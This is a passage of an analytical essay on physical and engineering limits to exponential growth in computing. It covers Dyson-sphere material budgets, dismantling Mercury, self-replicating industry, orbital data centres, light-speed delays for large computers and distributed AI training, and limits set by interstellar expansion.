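Only the first 13 of these doublings can happen on Earth. The other 31 need collectors in space, and each adds as much power as all the earlier ones together. The last would add half of the Sun's output in 18 months. If the collectors were at Earth's distance from the Sun, builders would have to install an area of them nearly six times Earth's surface every second.

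### How far the planets would stretch

The four rocky planets (Mercury, Venus, Earth and Mars) weigh 1.2 × 10²⁵ kilograms, and all eight planets together weigh 2.7 × 10²⁷. A larger sphere is colder and can erase more bits, but it spreads the same material over a larger area:

| Radius | Temperature | Area (m²) | Rocky planets, per m² | All planets, per m² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 AU | 394 K | 2.8 × 10²³ | 42 kg | 9,500 kg |
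| 15 AU | about 100 K | 6.3 × 10²⁵ | 190 g | 42 kg |
| 100 AU | 39 K | 2.8 × 10²⁷ | 4 g | 950 g |
| 10,000 AU | about 4 K | 2.8 × 10³¹ | 0.4 mg | 0.1 g |

There is plenty of material for a complete sphere of radiators at 1 AU. The radiators on the International Space Station weigh 14 to 17 kilograms per square metre, and Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* describes a carbon-fibre design that weighs 2.4. A sphere of the lighter radiators would weigh slightly more than Mars, and one built like the space station's would weigh nearly as much as Venus. The computers would add to that mass.

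For the 4 K sphere in the 2016 calculation, the rocky planets would provide only about 0.4 milligrams of material per square metre. That is about half the weight of a sheet of graphene, which is carbon one atom thick and weighs about 0.77 milligrams per square metre. A fine mesh could stretch the material further, because heat radiated at 4 K has wavelengths of around 0.7 millimetres and hardly passes through smaller holes. But the 0.4 milligrams would also have to include the computers and their wiring.

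Using the giant planets would raise the budget to 0.1 grams, but most of their mass is hydrogen and helium, which are poor building materials. Extracting the mass would also be slow, since lifting all of Jupiter's mass out of its own gravity takes at least 170 years of the Sun's entire energy output.

At 10,000 AU, each square metre of the sphere also gives off only about 14 microwatts, so builders would need some 50 square kilometres of radiator to get rid of the heat from a single H100.

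*The theoretical computational limit of the solar system* arrives at a similar sphere, with a radius of about 15 per cent of a light-year. Its author expects that anyone able to build it could already collect energy from other stars, such as Alpha Centauri. That seems right, since a second star would double the power, while doubling the erasure rate on the Sun's power alone would mean cooling the radiator, which takes 16 times the area.

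The schedule is an even bigger problem than the material. On the 2016 trend, computing power would reach the limit for a 1 AU sphere only ten years before the limit for a 10,000 AU sphere. The kinetic energy alone for moving the rocky planets' material that far in ten years would equal about 11,000 years of the Sun's output. Builders could start earlier, but they would then have less power to work with.

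Reaching the limit stated in the 2016 text, 10⁴⁸ bit writes per second, would require a sphere of only 100 AU. To keep to the trend, the sphere would have to expand from 1 AU to 100 AU in about five years. Moving all the rocky planets' material there in that time would use more than four years of the Sun's output, leaving little power for computing.

A sphere at about 100 K is much easier to build. Binder's lightest solar panel, a plastic film designed for use on Earth, weighs about 100 grams per square metre. If the whole sphere weighed no more than that per square metre, Mercury, Venus and Mars would provide enough material for a radius of about 14 AU, without using Earth. The sphere's temperature would be about 104 K, close to the 100 K that Wright considered reasonable in a review. It could erase about 3.8 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second, about 38 per cent of the stated 10⁴⁸.

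### Taking Mercury apart

The best-known plan for getting the material comes from Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, who wanted to show that a civilization could soon power probes to other galaxies. They chose Mercury because it is close to the Sun and rich in metal. Machines would mine the planet, throw the material into space and turn it into collectors, which would send power back for more mining. The plan makes five assumptions:

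- The project starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
- A third of the sunlight that the collectors catch arrives at Mercury as usable power.
- A tenth of that power goes into launching material, and the rest goes into processing it or is lost.
- Turning the material into collectors and placing them in orbit takes five years.
- Half of the planet's material is suitable for collectors.

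On these assumptions, dismantling Mercury would take 31 years and 85 days, with most of its mass removed in the last four years. The final batch of material would need another five years of processing, so completing the swarm would take about 36 years. The swarm's power would double roughly every eight months, more than twice as fast as the 2016 trend.

Almost all of the delay comes from the five years of processing. If processing took six months instead, the same arithmetic shows that Mercury would be used up in about six years. Energy adds little delay, because lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes about nine megajoules, and at these efficiencies a square metre of collector supplies as much energy as was spent on it in about three days.

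The five years are a guess, and Armstrong and Sandberg say the details matter little as long as the feedback loop works. They also assume that machines can automate any task, including building more machines. The 31 years begin only once self-replicating machines and AI exist, which they consider plausible over the next few millennia.

Heat is a problem for the plan. The blogger thequantummilkman calculates in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* that Mercury's surface would have to reach about 97,000 K to radiate away the Sun's whole output. The plan needs less than 1 per cent of that output while Mercury still exists, because most of the collectors are still being processed when the last rock leaves. Even that much power would heat the surface to about 20,000 K, and no known material stays solid much above 4,000 K.

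The heat therefore limits how fast Mercury can be dismantled. If half of the energy lifts material and the other half heats the surface, removing the whole planet takes about 50 years with the surface at 4,000 K. At 2,000 K, where much of the rock and metal is already melting, it takes about 850 years. If only a tenth of the energy lifts material, as Armstrong and Sandberg assume, and the rest heats the surface, removal takes nine times as long. Moving the processing into orbit would avoid much of this surface heating.

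The best solution is to make the collectors lighter. Armstrong and Sandberg get their figure of 3.92 kilograms per square metre by spreading half of Mercury's mass over a sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun. That gives a layer of iron half a millimetre thick, which they call "ample". They expect real collectors to be films about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, held up by struts. An iron film that thin weighs 8 grams per square metre. If the struts brought the total to 100 grams per square metre, the sphere would need 1.3 per cent of Mercury's mass.

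Removing the outermost 1.3 per cent of the planet requires about 2 per cent of the energy needed to dismantle all of it. At a surface temperature of 2,000 K, with half of the energy going into lifting, that would take about 18 years. So the objection rules out dismantling the whole planet in 31 years, but a light swarm could still be finished in a few decades.

Asteroids could also supply material. They are small and far apart, so they lose heat easily and lifting material off them takes little energy. The asteroid belt weighs about 2.4 × 10²¹ kilograms, less than a hundredth of Mercury. Spread at 100 grams per square metre, its material would still cover more than half of a sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun.

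These figures are for collectors only. A swarm that computes also needs chips and radiators. The radiators, at 2.4 kilograms per square metre, would far outweigh the film.

### Industry that copies itself

Binder has studied the growth of automated industry on Earth in more detail. The key quantity is the energy payback time, which is how long a power source takes to produce the energy used to build it. This time limits how fast a power supply that builds itself can grow.

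Today's silicon panels take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them, largely because manufacturers make them to last for decades. Binder's film only has to last one year, because when the fleet doubles every few weeks, old panels soon make up only a small share of it. With batteries for the night and 1,000-kilometre power lines, the film generates the energy used to make it in about ten days. After accounting for factories and supply-chain delays, Binder finds that solar power could double every ten days to a month.

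This is the fastest growth that energy would allow, but other constraints may slow it. The design relies on abundant robot labour and a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale. Binder thinks robots, vehicles and chips could be harder to multiply than panels, because they have much longer supply chains.

Collectors in space would have some advantages over the film, since they need no batteries and the computers can sit right next to them. In constant sunlight at Earth's distance from the Sun, the film alone would generate as much energy as it took to make in about three hours. But it would have to survive radiation and high temperatures, and somebody would have to mine and process its materials far from Earth.

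The economy as a whole would grow more slowly. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) used US government tables of what each industry buys from the others. If AI and robots did all the work using 2017 production methods, output could double about once a year. Without fossil fuels, it would double closer to every two years. Growth would be slower at first because the world has few robots. Electricity generation would take about four years to double the first time and two years the second.

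Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* reaches similar numbers and adds a later stage. In the first stage, AIs direct human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robot factories then take over and copy themselves about once a year. In the last stage, nanotechnology (molecular-scale machines) could double in number in days or weeks. The evidence for this stage is weaker than for the first two, since it rests on the growth of living things and on how costs have fallen as industries gained experience.

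These rates give very different times for the 44 doublings:

| Growth rate | Doubling time | Time for 44 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent a year | 35 years | about 1,500 years |
| Binder, automated economy without fossil fuels | about 2 years | 88 years |
| 2016 trend | 18 months | 66 years |
| Binder, automated economy | about 1 year | 44 years |
| Armstrong and Sandberg, Mercury | about 8 months | 30 years |
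| Binder, fastest growth of solar power | 10 days to a month | 1 to 4 years |

None of these writers claims that their growth rate would hold all the way. Binder's figures are for Earth, where land runs out after about eight doublings, and Armstrong and Sandberg's are for a swarm near Mercury. Still, doubling every 18 months is not especially fast for self-replicating industry, though it is far faster than any economy dependent on human workers has grown.

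### How quickly could AI build it?

Some writers expect AI to bring about such projects very quickly. Ajeya Cotra has argued that superhuman AIs would likely develop "truly sci-fi technologies like near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology" a year or two after they begin doing research. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes this as an example of a common view that often includes Dyson swarms.

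Epoch AI finds it plausible that AIs would improve very quickly once they do all AI research, but objects that people have thought a lot about how good AIs might become and very little about how difficult the technologies are. Binder's study of solar power is the only public one it could name that works out what could be built from explicit assumptions about AI. Armstrong and Sandberg worked out the physics of dismantling Mercury but did not say how many AI workers the project would have or how fast they would think.

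Epoch AI proposes picking one technology, defining it exactly, and estimating how long a given number of AIs with given abilities would need to build it. It argues that we can learn from estimates for weaker AIs even if nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do. If a billion AIs as good as top human experts could build something in a few years, a billion smarter ones could too.

Epoch AI also points out that this kind of engineering on paper has worked before. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuels could take a rocket into space, 41 years before one reached it. Epoch AI admits that it chose its examples because they succeeded. The examples are also better evidence of what is possible than of when it will happen, and the 2016 calculation needs a date.

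At one doubling a month, the 44 doublings would take less than four years, but every step from mining to launch would have to keep up. Removing 1.3 per cent of Mercury in one year would also mean running its surface at about 4,000 K, and clever engineering can only partly avoid this heat limit. A light swarm of collectors within a few years of full automation is therefore not clearly impossible, but a few decades is much easier to defend because the faster schedule would need nearly everything to work close to its physical limits.

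If automation arrives in the next decade or two, the collectors would be finished well before 2160, even if building them took a few decades. Humanity would then have the Sun's power earlier than the trend predicts, and the constant 18-month doubling would be too slow.

### Computers in orbit in late 2026

Companies have begun to put AI chips in space on a tiny scale. On 1 October 2026 Google launched a prototype satellite for Project Suncatcher, its research project on solar-powered computing in orbit. The satellite carries four of Google's own AI chips (Rojas 2026, *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*). By the end of the month it had returned its first answer from an AI model, which Beals (2026), in *We've received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite*, calls the first from a data-centre chip of this type in orbit. China's Three-Body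 Computing Constellation already had 12 satellites operating and had run one of Alibaba's language models.

The main advantage of collecting solar power in orbit is the extra sunlight. In Xinhua's *Google launches satellite carrying AI chips to test performance in space* (2026), Google says up to eight times as much solar power is available there as on Earth. Forethought estimates three to five times as much, because it compares a panel in orbit with one at an excellent site on the ground.

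In January 2026 SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. It described them as a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization" (quoted in FCC, 2026), meaning one that uses the full power of its star. The FCC approved the plan on 25 November. *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026) lists the deadlines as one satellite by November 2033, a tenth of them by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. Astronomers and space-safety groups had warned about light pollution, collisions and the effects of so many satellites burning up in the atmosphere. The FCC replied that effects on astronomy and the environment were outside its jurisdiction.

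Even with approval, the satellites may not fly. Forethought estimates that a launch costs about $1,500 per kilogram today. If launches cost about $250 per kilogram, solar power in orbit would match the cost of off-grid power on Earth, and at $50 it would be cheaper than any present source on the ground. Both prices depend on SpaceX making its Starship rocket as reusable as the Falcon. Forethought doubts that orbit will host a meaningful share of the world's computing before 2030, but thinks it could host much of the new capacity during the 2030s.

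Forethought expects light radiators to make up only 2 to 5 per cent of the total cost, so it disagrees with the common criticism that cooling is the fatal problem. It is more concerned about repairs, because about 9 per cent of chips fail each year and nobody would replace them in orbit. To compensate, operators would have to launch roughly 40 per cent more panels, radiators and other equipment over five years.

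If each satellite in the approved fleet used 100 kilowatts, an assumption made here for illustration, a million of them would use 100 gigawatts, nearly twice what all data centres used in 2025. Their radiators would weigh 280,000 to 590,000 tonnes at the performance Forethought expects. Launching the radiators alone would cost $420 billion to $880 billion at today's price, or $70 billion to $150 billion at $250 per kilogram.

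The fleet is tiny compared with a Dyson sphere. Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, gives the satellites' size as 70 to 75 metres. Even if each satellite were a solid square of panels 75 metres on a side, a million of them would catch about 8 terawatts, or one part in 50 trillion of the Sun's output.

Growing from 100 gigawatts to the Sun's total output would take another 52 doublings. If all the satellites were in place by 2040 and their power then doubled every 18 months, they would get there in about 2118. They could not do it in orbit around Earth, because a complete shell of satellites at an altitude of 1,000 kilometres would catch only a third more sunlight than Earth does. The fleet would form that shell after 21 doublings, in about 2072, and would leave the planet in the dark.

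The remaining 31 doublings would have to take place around the Sun, and rockets could not launch enough material from Earth. Even at $50 per kilogram, launching the lightweight radiators for a 1 AU sphere would cost roughly 300 billion years of world economic output. The material would have to come from Mercury, the asteroids or other bodies with weak gravity, but spacecraft have so far brought back about 127 grams of asteroid material.

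## Light-speed delays in computation and expansion

The solar limit is the total for all erasures in a Dyson sphere, however far apart they happen. Delays between distant parts of the sphere do not change that total, so the date of 2160 stays the same, but they restrict what the computer could be used for. The speed of light also limits growth after 2160, when computers would need the power of other stars.

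### Delays in processor cycles

Light takes 8.3 minutes to travel 1 AU and about 58 days to travel 10,000 AU. A processor running at 2 GHz, roughly the speed of present AI chips, completes 10¹² cycles while a signal crosses 1 AU and 10¹⁶ while it crosses 10,000 AU. If a neuron's cycle takes a millisecond, a brain needs 32 years to complete 10¹² cycles and more than 300,000 years to complete 10¹⁶.

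Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, compares machines by the number of cycles that pass while a signal crosses them:

S = length ÷ (signal speed × cycle time).

S is the ratio of signal delay to cycle time. For a human brain it is about 1, because a signal travelling 0.1 metres at 100 metres per second takes a millisecond, the same as a cycle. For a 1999 microprocessor, S was 0.001 to 0.01. For a Dyson sphere at 1 AU whose parts switch in a picosecond, the average delay is 660 seconds and S is about 7 × 10¹⁴.

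Faster processors increase S, and faster signals can do little to reduce it. Sandberg points out in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018) that radio already travels at nearly the speed of light and signals in optical fibre at about 70 per cent of it. A faster machine therefore has to be smaller to keep its parts synchronised. With S at 1, it can be 30 centimetres across if its cycle takes a nanosecond, but only 0.3 millimetres if its cycle takes a picosecond.

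A 2011 LessWrong forum post, *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*, applies light-speed delays to minds. A mind that thinks a million times faster than a person would experience a year every 30 seconds, and light would seem to move at 300 metres per second, about as fast as an airliner. At a billion times human speed, light would seem to move at 30 centimetres per second, not the 300 centimetres given in the post. The post predicts that such minds will be small and will drift apart culturally, as human groups did when messages took months.

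A mind could also be large and slow. Sandberg (1999) estimates that a mind working at human speed could extend over at most 30,000 kilometres, because a human mind acts as a whole within tenths of a second. By the same reasoning, a mind that filled a 1 AU sphere would have to think roughly 10,000 times more slowly than a person. Sandberg conjectures that a hierarchy could ease this limit, with local parts reacting quickly and higher levels intervening only occasionally. Human brains work somewhat like this, since much perception and movement happens before a person is aware of it.

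### Which tasks survive the delay

Whether a task suits a large computer depends on its critical path, the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. Sandberg's 2018 paper gives the example of adding a list of numbers. One processor needs about a million steps to add a million numbers. Enough processors working at the same time can add pairs of numbers, then pairs of the results, and finish in 20 rounds. Calculating the orbits of three bodies that attract one another can't be sped up this way, because each position depends on the previous one.

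Under Amdahl's law, if a fraction s of the work must happen in sequence, extra processors can speed up the whole task by a factor of at most 1/s. If one step in a million is sequential, the speed-up cannot exceed a million, even on a Dyson sphere with the 10³⁹ processing nodes that Sandberg imagines in his 1999 paper.

Light-speed delays greatly slow long chains of dependent steps. If every step needs data from a random place elsewhere on the sphere, a chain could complete about 47,000 steps a year on a 1 AU sphere and fewer than five on a 10,000 AU sphere. A 2 GHz processor goes through 47,000 cycles in 24 microseconds. A chain that fits on one chip avoids the delay but gains nothing from the rest of the sphere.

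Light-speed delays slow independent tasks very little. The parts of a sphere could test different designs or run separate simulations, and the delay would matter only when they received instructions and returned results. Adding numbers also works well if neighbouring parts combine theirs first. Only the last few partial sums then have to cross the sphere, so a 1 AU sphere could add up numbers from all its parts in about an hour.

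In the 2016 calculation, replaying evolution is supposed to take a few minutes on a sphere with a radius of 10,000 AU, but light needs 116 days to cross that sphere. If cells copy their DNA every 10⁶ seconds for 10¹⁷ seconds, as in the text's own figures, there are 10¹¹ generations in a row. Fitting them into 100 seconds leaves a nanosecond for each, and light travels only 30 centimetres in that time.

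Distant populations would not have to interact in every generation. But even if the far sides of the computer exchanged data only once per 1,000 simulated years, the replay would take about a million years on the 10,000 AU sphere and a century on a 1 AU sphere. The larger sphere would be much better suited to running a million separate replays, each small enough to fit in one part of it. A programmer would need to search through many replays like this if intelligence evolved on Earth by luck.

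### Cold and large or hot and compact

The erasure rate grows with the square root of the radius because larger spheres are colder, while the delay grows in direct proportion to the radius. Increasing the radius from 1 to 10,000 AU multiplies the rate by 100 and the delay by 10,000.

| Radius | Erasures per second | Delay over one radius | Cycles at 2 GHz | Erasures during the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
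| 1 AU | 10⁴⁷ | 8.3 minutes | 10¹² | 5 × 10⁴⁹ |
| 15 AU | 4 × 10⁴⁷ | 2.1 hours | 1.5 × 10¹³ | 3 × 10⁵¹ |
| 100 AU | 10⁴⁸ | 14 hours | 10¹⁴ | 5 × 10⁵² |
| 10,000 AU | 10⁴⁹ | 58 days | 10¹⁶ | 5 × 10⁵⁵ |

The best size depends on how much work the parts can do between messages. In a simple model, the computer works in rounds. In each round it performs W erasures and then sends results over a distance of one radius, R. If a is the erasure rate at 1 AU and R is in AU, a round takes

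W ÷ (a√R) + 499R seconds.

A round is shortest when computing takes twice as long as signalling, so the best radius is proportional to W^(2/3), where W is the number of erasures per round. A radius of 1 AU is best for rounds of about 10⁵⁰ erasures, which take 25 minutes each. The 10,000 AU sphere would finish the same erasures in ten seconds, but its signals would then take 58 days. This larger radius is best only for rounds of 10⁵⁶ erasures, a million times the number of operations that the 2016 calculation gives for the whole history of life.

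If signal delays are ignored, a very cold sphere looks better. A colder shell needs less energy per erasure, but it extracts less work from sunlight as it nears the temperature of the sky. Sandberg's 1999 paper balances these effects and finds the optimum is a shell at 6 K, 629 light-hours (about 4,500 AU) from the Sun. (The paper gives its capacity as 1.2 × 10⁵⁰ erasures per second, but the formula yields about 3.5 × 10⁴⁸.) Sandberg calls this shell far too large to be practical because of the material it needs and the signal delays.

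Laughlin, Adams and colleagues did allow for communication in their design for a computing dust cloud, which Centauri Dreams describes. The cloud surrounds an old, swollen star that sheds carbon-rich dust, and tiny devices made from the dust communicate by radio. The maximum computing rate is 3 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second, though communication and entropy reduce it in practice. The best size is 220 AU, at a temperature of 150 to 200 K. The cloud would have about the mass of the Earth and would need rebuilding every 300 years because the star's wind carries the dust away.

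A signal takes about 30 hours to travel 220 AU, but the cloud is large mainly because the star is bright. To keep a surface of that size at 150 to 200 K, the star must emit 1,000 to 3,000 times as much power as the Sun. Around the Sun, a sphere at those temperatures would have a radius of 4 to 7 AU and a delay of an hour or less. This comparison considers only temperature, and the best size also depends on how the dust flows, but it puts the design much closer to the 1 AU sphere than to the one in the 2016 calculation.

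At the opposite extreme, Sandberg's 1999 paper sketches a solid computer, a diamond-like sphere with a radius of 9,000 kilometres, close to the size at which its own gravity would crush the chemical bonds. Light travels from its centre to its surface in 0.03 seconds. At 4 K, however, its small surface can radiate only 10¹⁰ watts, enough for 2.6 × 10³² erasures per second. To reach Sandberg's upper estimate of 10⁴⁹ operations per second, the computer would have to be so nearly reversible that it erased only one bit every 4 × 10¹⁶ operations.

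Wiring would fill almost all of this sphere. The number of processors grows with the cube of the radius and the length of each long-distance link grows with the radius, so the total volume of the links grows with the fourth power of the radius. In Sandberg's example, the links take up about 2,200 times as much space as the processors, which form a layer 1.35 kilometres thick around the links.

### Training AI on many chips

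Delays already limit computers on Earth, such as those used for AI training. Many chips can process different examples at once, but each example has to pass through the network's layers in order, and each update to the network has to finish before the next begins. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculated how large a three-month training run could become before these sequential steps stopped it from growing.

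Their example network has 100 blocks, and each update involves 400 matrix multiplications in a row. They allow 9 microseconds for each, about half of it for starting the multiplication on a chip and the rest for communication. An update therefore takes at least

400 × 9 microseconds = 3.6 milliseconds,

and three months is long enough for about 2.2 billion updates. If each update uses 4 million tokens (short pieces of text), the run can process about 9 × 10¹⁵ tokens. By the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a network with 4 × 10¹⁴ parameters, and training it takes about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Adding chips does not raise this limit because it does not shorten the chain.

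Chips would start to sit idle long before runs reach the latency limit. With H100s, efficiency falls noticeably above about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP because data cannot move quickly enough within and between the chips. If the largest runs now use 10²⁷ FLOP and grow 3.6-fold a year, they will reach that point in about 2029 and the latency limit in about 2034.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that a tenfold cut in latency, together with very fast links between all chips, would let efficient runs grow to 5 × 10³¹ FLOP. Larger batches could raise the limit much more, since it grows with the square of the number of tokens per update. Beyond a certain batch size, though, extra examples hardly improve an update, and researchers do not know how quickly that size grows as models improve. On an optimistic assumption, the latency limit rises to 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP, and a run of that size would use more energy than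 the world does in a year.

The limit also grows with the square of the training time. Cotra's estimate for evolution is 10⁴¹ FLOP. On the original assumptions, a single training run of that size would take nearly 18,000 years, regardless of the number of chips. Evolution did not have this problem because animals lived in parallel.

Developers normally train a large model at one site, where delays are short. DiLoCo, a method from 2023, lets several sites train a model together. Each site trains its own copy for H steps, and then the sites combine their changes, so they communicate about H times less often. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) notes that training the copies separately makes them combine less well.

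In *A Link Budget for Learning*, Reddy (2026) simulated four sites that exchanged updates with a hub over 1,000 kilometres of fibre. On a small task, the sites could send 5 bits per value instead of 16, which tripled the update rate, and could miss 2 per cent of exchanges with little harm. Random link errors did more harm over time because they made the copies of the model drift apart. In one setup, the model's error was 0.8 per cent higher than with a perfect link after 40 rounds and 29 per cent higher after 640. Sending every site an exact copy every ten rounds reduced the gap to about 1 per cent. The network for this task had only 22,000 parameters, and Reddy's tests of training a language model from scratch covered only the early stages.

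Other recent methods do not wait for every site. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) lets groups of chips train independently while a central program combines updates from whichever groups have sent them. The team simulated failures among 2.4 million chips, assuming that each chip fails once a year, so that one fails every 13 seconds. A single tightly linked system spent 40 per cent of its time on useful work, compared with 86 per cent for 16 independent groups. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) goes further by letting the copies differ, as long as regular mixing keeps the differences small.

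A Dyson sphere would need methods like these. If each of the 400 multiplications required a signal across a 1 AU sphere, one update would take three days. With one exchange per round, an average round trip of 22 minutes would allow about 5,900 rounds in three months, a reasonable number. But at one training step per second, each site would take about 1,300 steps between exchanges, far more than the 8 and 50 that Reddy tested. On a 10,000 AU sphere, a single round trip would take five months.

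### Growth beyond the Sun

Once irreversible computers reach the solar limit, they can keep growing only by using other stars, and material has to travel there more slowly than light. The nearest, Proxima Centauri, is 4.2 light years away and very dim. Its two larger neighbours, slightly further away, together emit about twice as much power as the Sun.

The 2016 trend grows sevenfold in the 4.2 years light takes to reach the nearest star. If computers reached the solar limit in 2160, they would need the power of a second Sun by late 2161, at least two and a half years before anything launched in 2160 could reach that star. Setting out earlier would only postpone the problem.

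The reason is geometric. Suppose that a civilization spreads out from a point in all directions at speed v and immediately uses everything it reaches. After time t it occupies a volume of

V = (4/3)π(vt)³,

which grows at a relative rate of (dV/dt)/V = 3/t. Exponential growth with a doubling time D has a constant relative rate of ln 2/D. The two rates are equal when

t = 3D ÷ ln 2 = 3 × 1.5 years ÷ 0.693 ≈ 6.5 years.

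After 6.5 years, even expansion at the speed of light adds volume too slowly to keep doubling it every 18 months. Slower ships fall behind at the same time, because the speed cancels out of the calculation, but they have covered less volume by then. The volume's doubling time keeps lengthening, to about 26 years after a century and 260 years after a millennium.

The trend would soon require more stars than expansion at light speed could reach. Fifty-five years after 2160, it would need the power of about 10¹¹ Suns, roughly as many as the Milky Way has stars, but light takes tens of thousands of years to reach the galaxy's far edge. After a century, it would need the power of 10²⁰ Suns, but only some 15,000 stars lie within 100 light years, and most are dimmer than the Sun.

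*Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* argues that fast-thinking civilizations would not bother travelling to other stars. A trip of centuries would seem to last hundreds of millions of years to minds running a million times faster than ours, and investing in denser, faster computers would benefit them much sooner. In the discussion below the post, critics reply that such minds could slow themselves down for the journey, and that only one of many independent groups would have to want to go. Another objection is that minds this fast would soon reach the limits of miniaturization, after which groups would compete for resources. This objection seems the strongest here, because a civilization at the solar limit would gain little from further miniaturization unless reversible computing works at that scale.

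### Moore's law in an accelerating universe

The expansion of the universe limits computation even for a civilization with unlimited time. Because the expansion is accelerating, the distance to galaxies beyond a certain horizon grows too fast for light ever to cross it. Krauss and Starkman used this in *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004) to calculate how many bits any civilization could process in the entire future.

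In one proposed scenario, a civilization sends out machines that copy themselves and spread at nearly the speed of light, turning matter into radiation and beaming it home. Only matter within half the horizon distance, about 7 billion light years, can return its energy. This region is an eighth of the volume inside the horizon, and the expansion of space weakens the returning radiation by another factor of eight on average. The civilization therefore collects at most a 64th of the energy, or about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules.

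Dividing this energy by kT ln 2 at the temperature of the horizon's radiation, about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ K, gives 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits. Leaving the computers where the matter is and sending only their results home would yield about a sixth as many, because those computers would eventually lose contact.

Krauss and Starkman conclude that Moore's law cannot continue for more than 600 years. They do not show how they convert bits to years, but the total of 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits is about 2³⁹⁹, and 399 doublings of 18 months take 598 years. This seems to start the count from a single bit. If the count instead starts from 10¹⁹ operations per second in 2016, with one bit for each operation, the world's computers would use up the total in about 2480.

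Both figures are far too generous as forecasts, because collecting the energy would take billions of years and the trend would require all of it within a few centuries. The cubic limit on expansion would end exponential growth much sooner. Like the solar limit, the total leaves out reversible computing. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) recounts an earlier dispute in which Krauss and Starkman accepted that such computing is possible in theory but doubted that it could sustain life forever, mainly because no computer can erase information reversibly.
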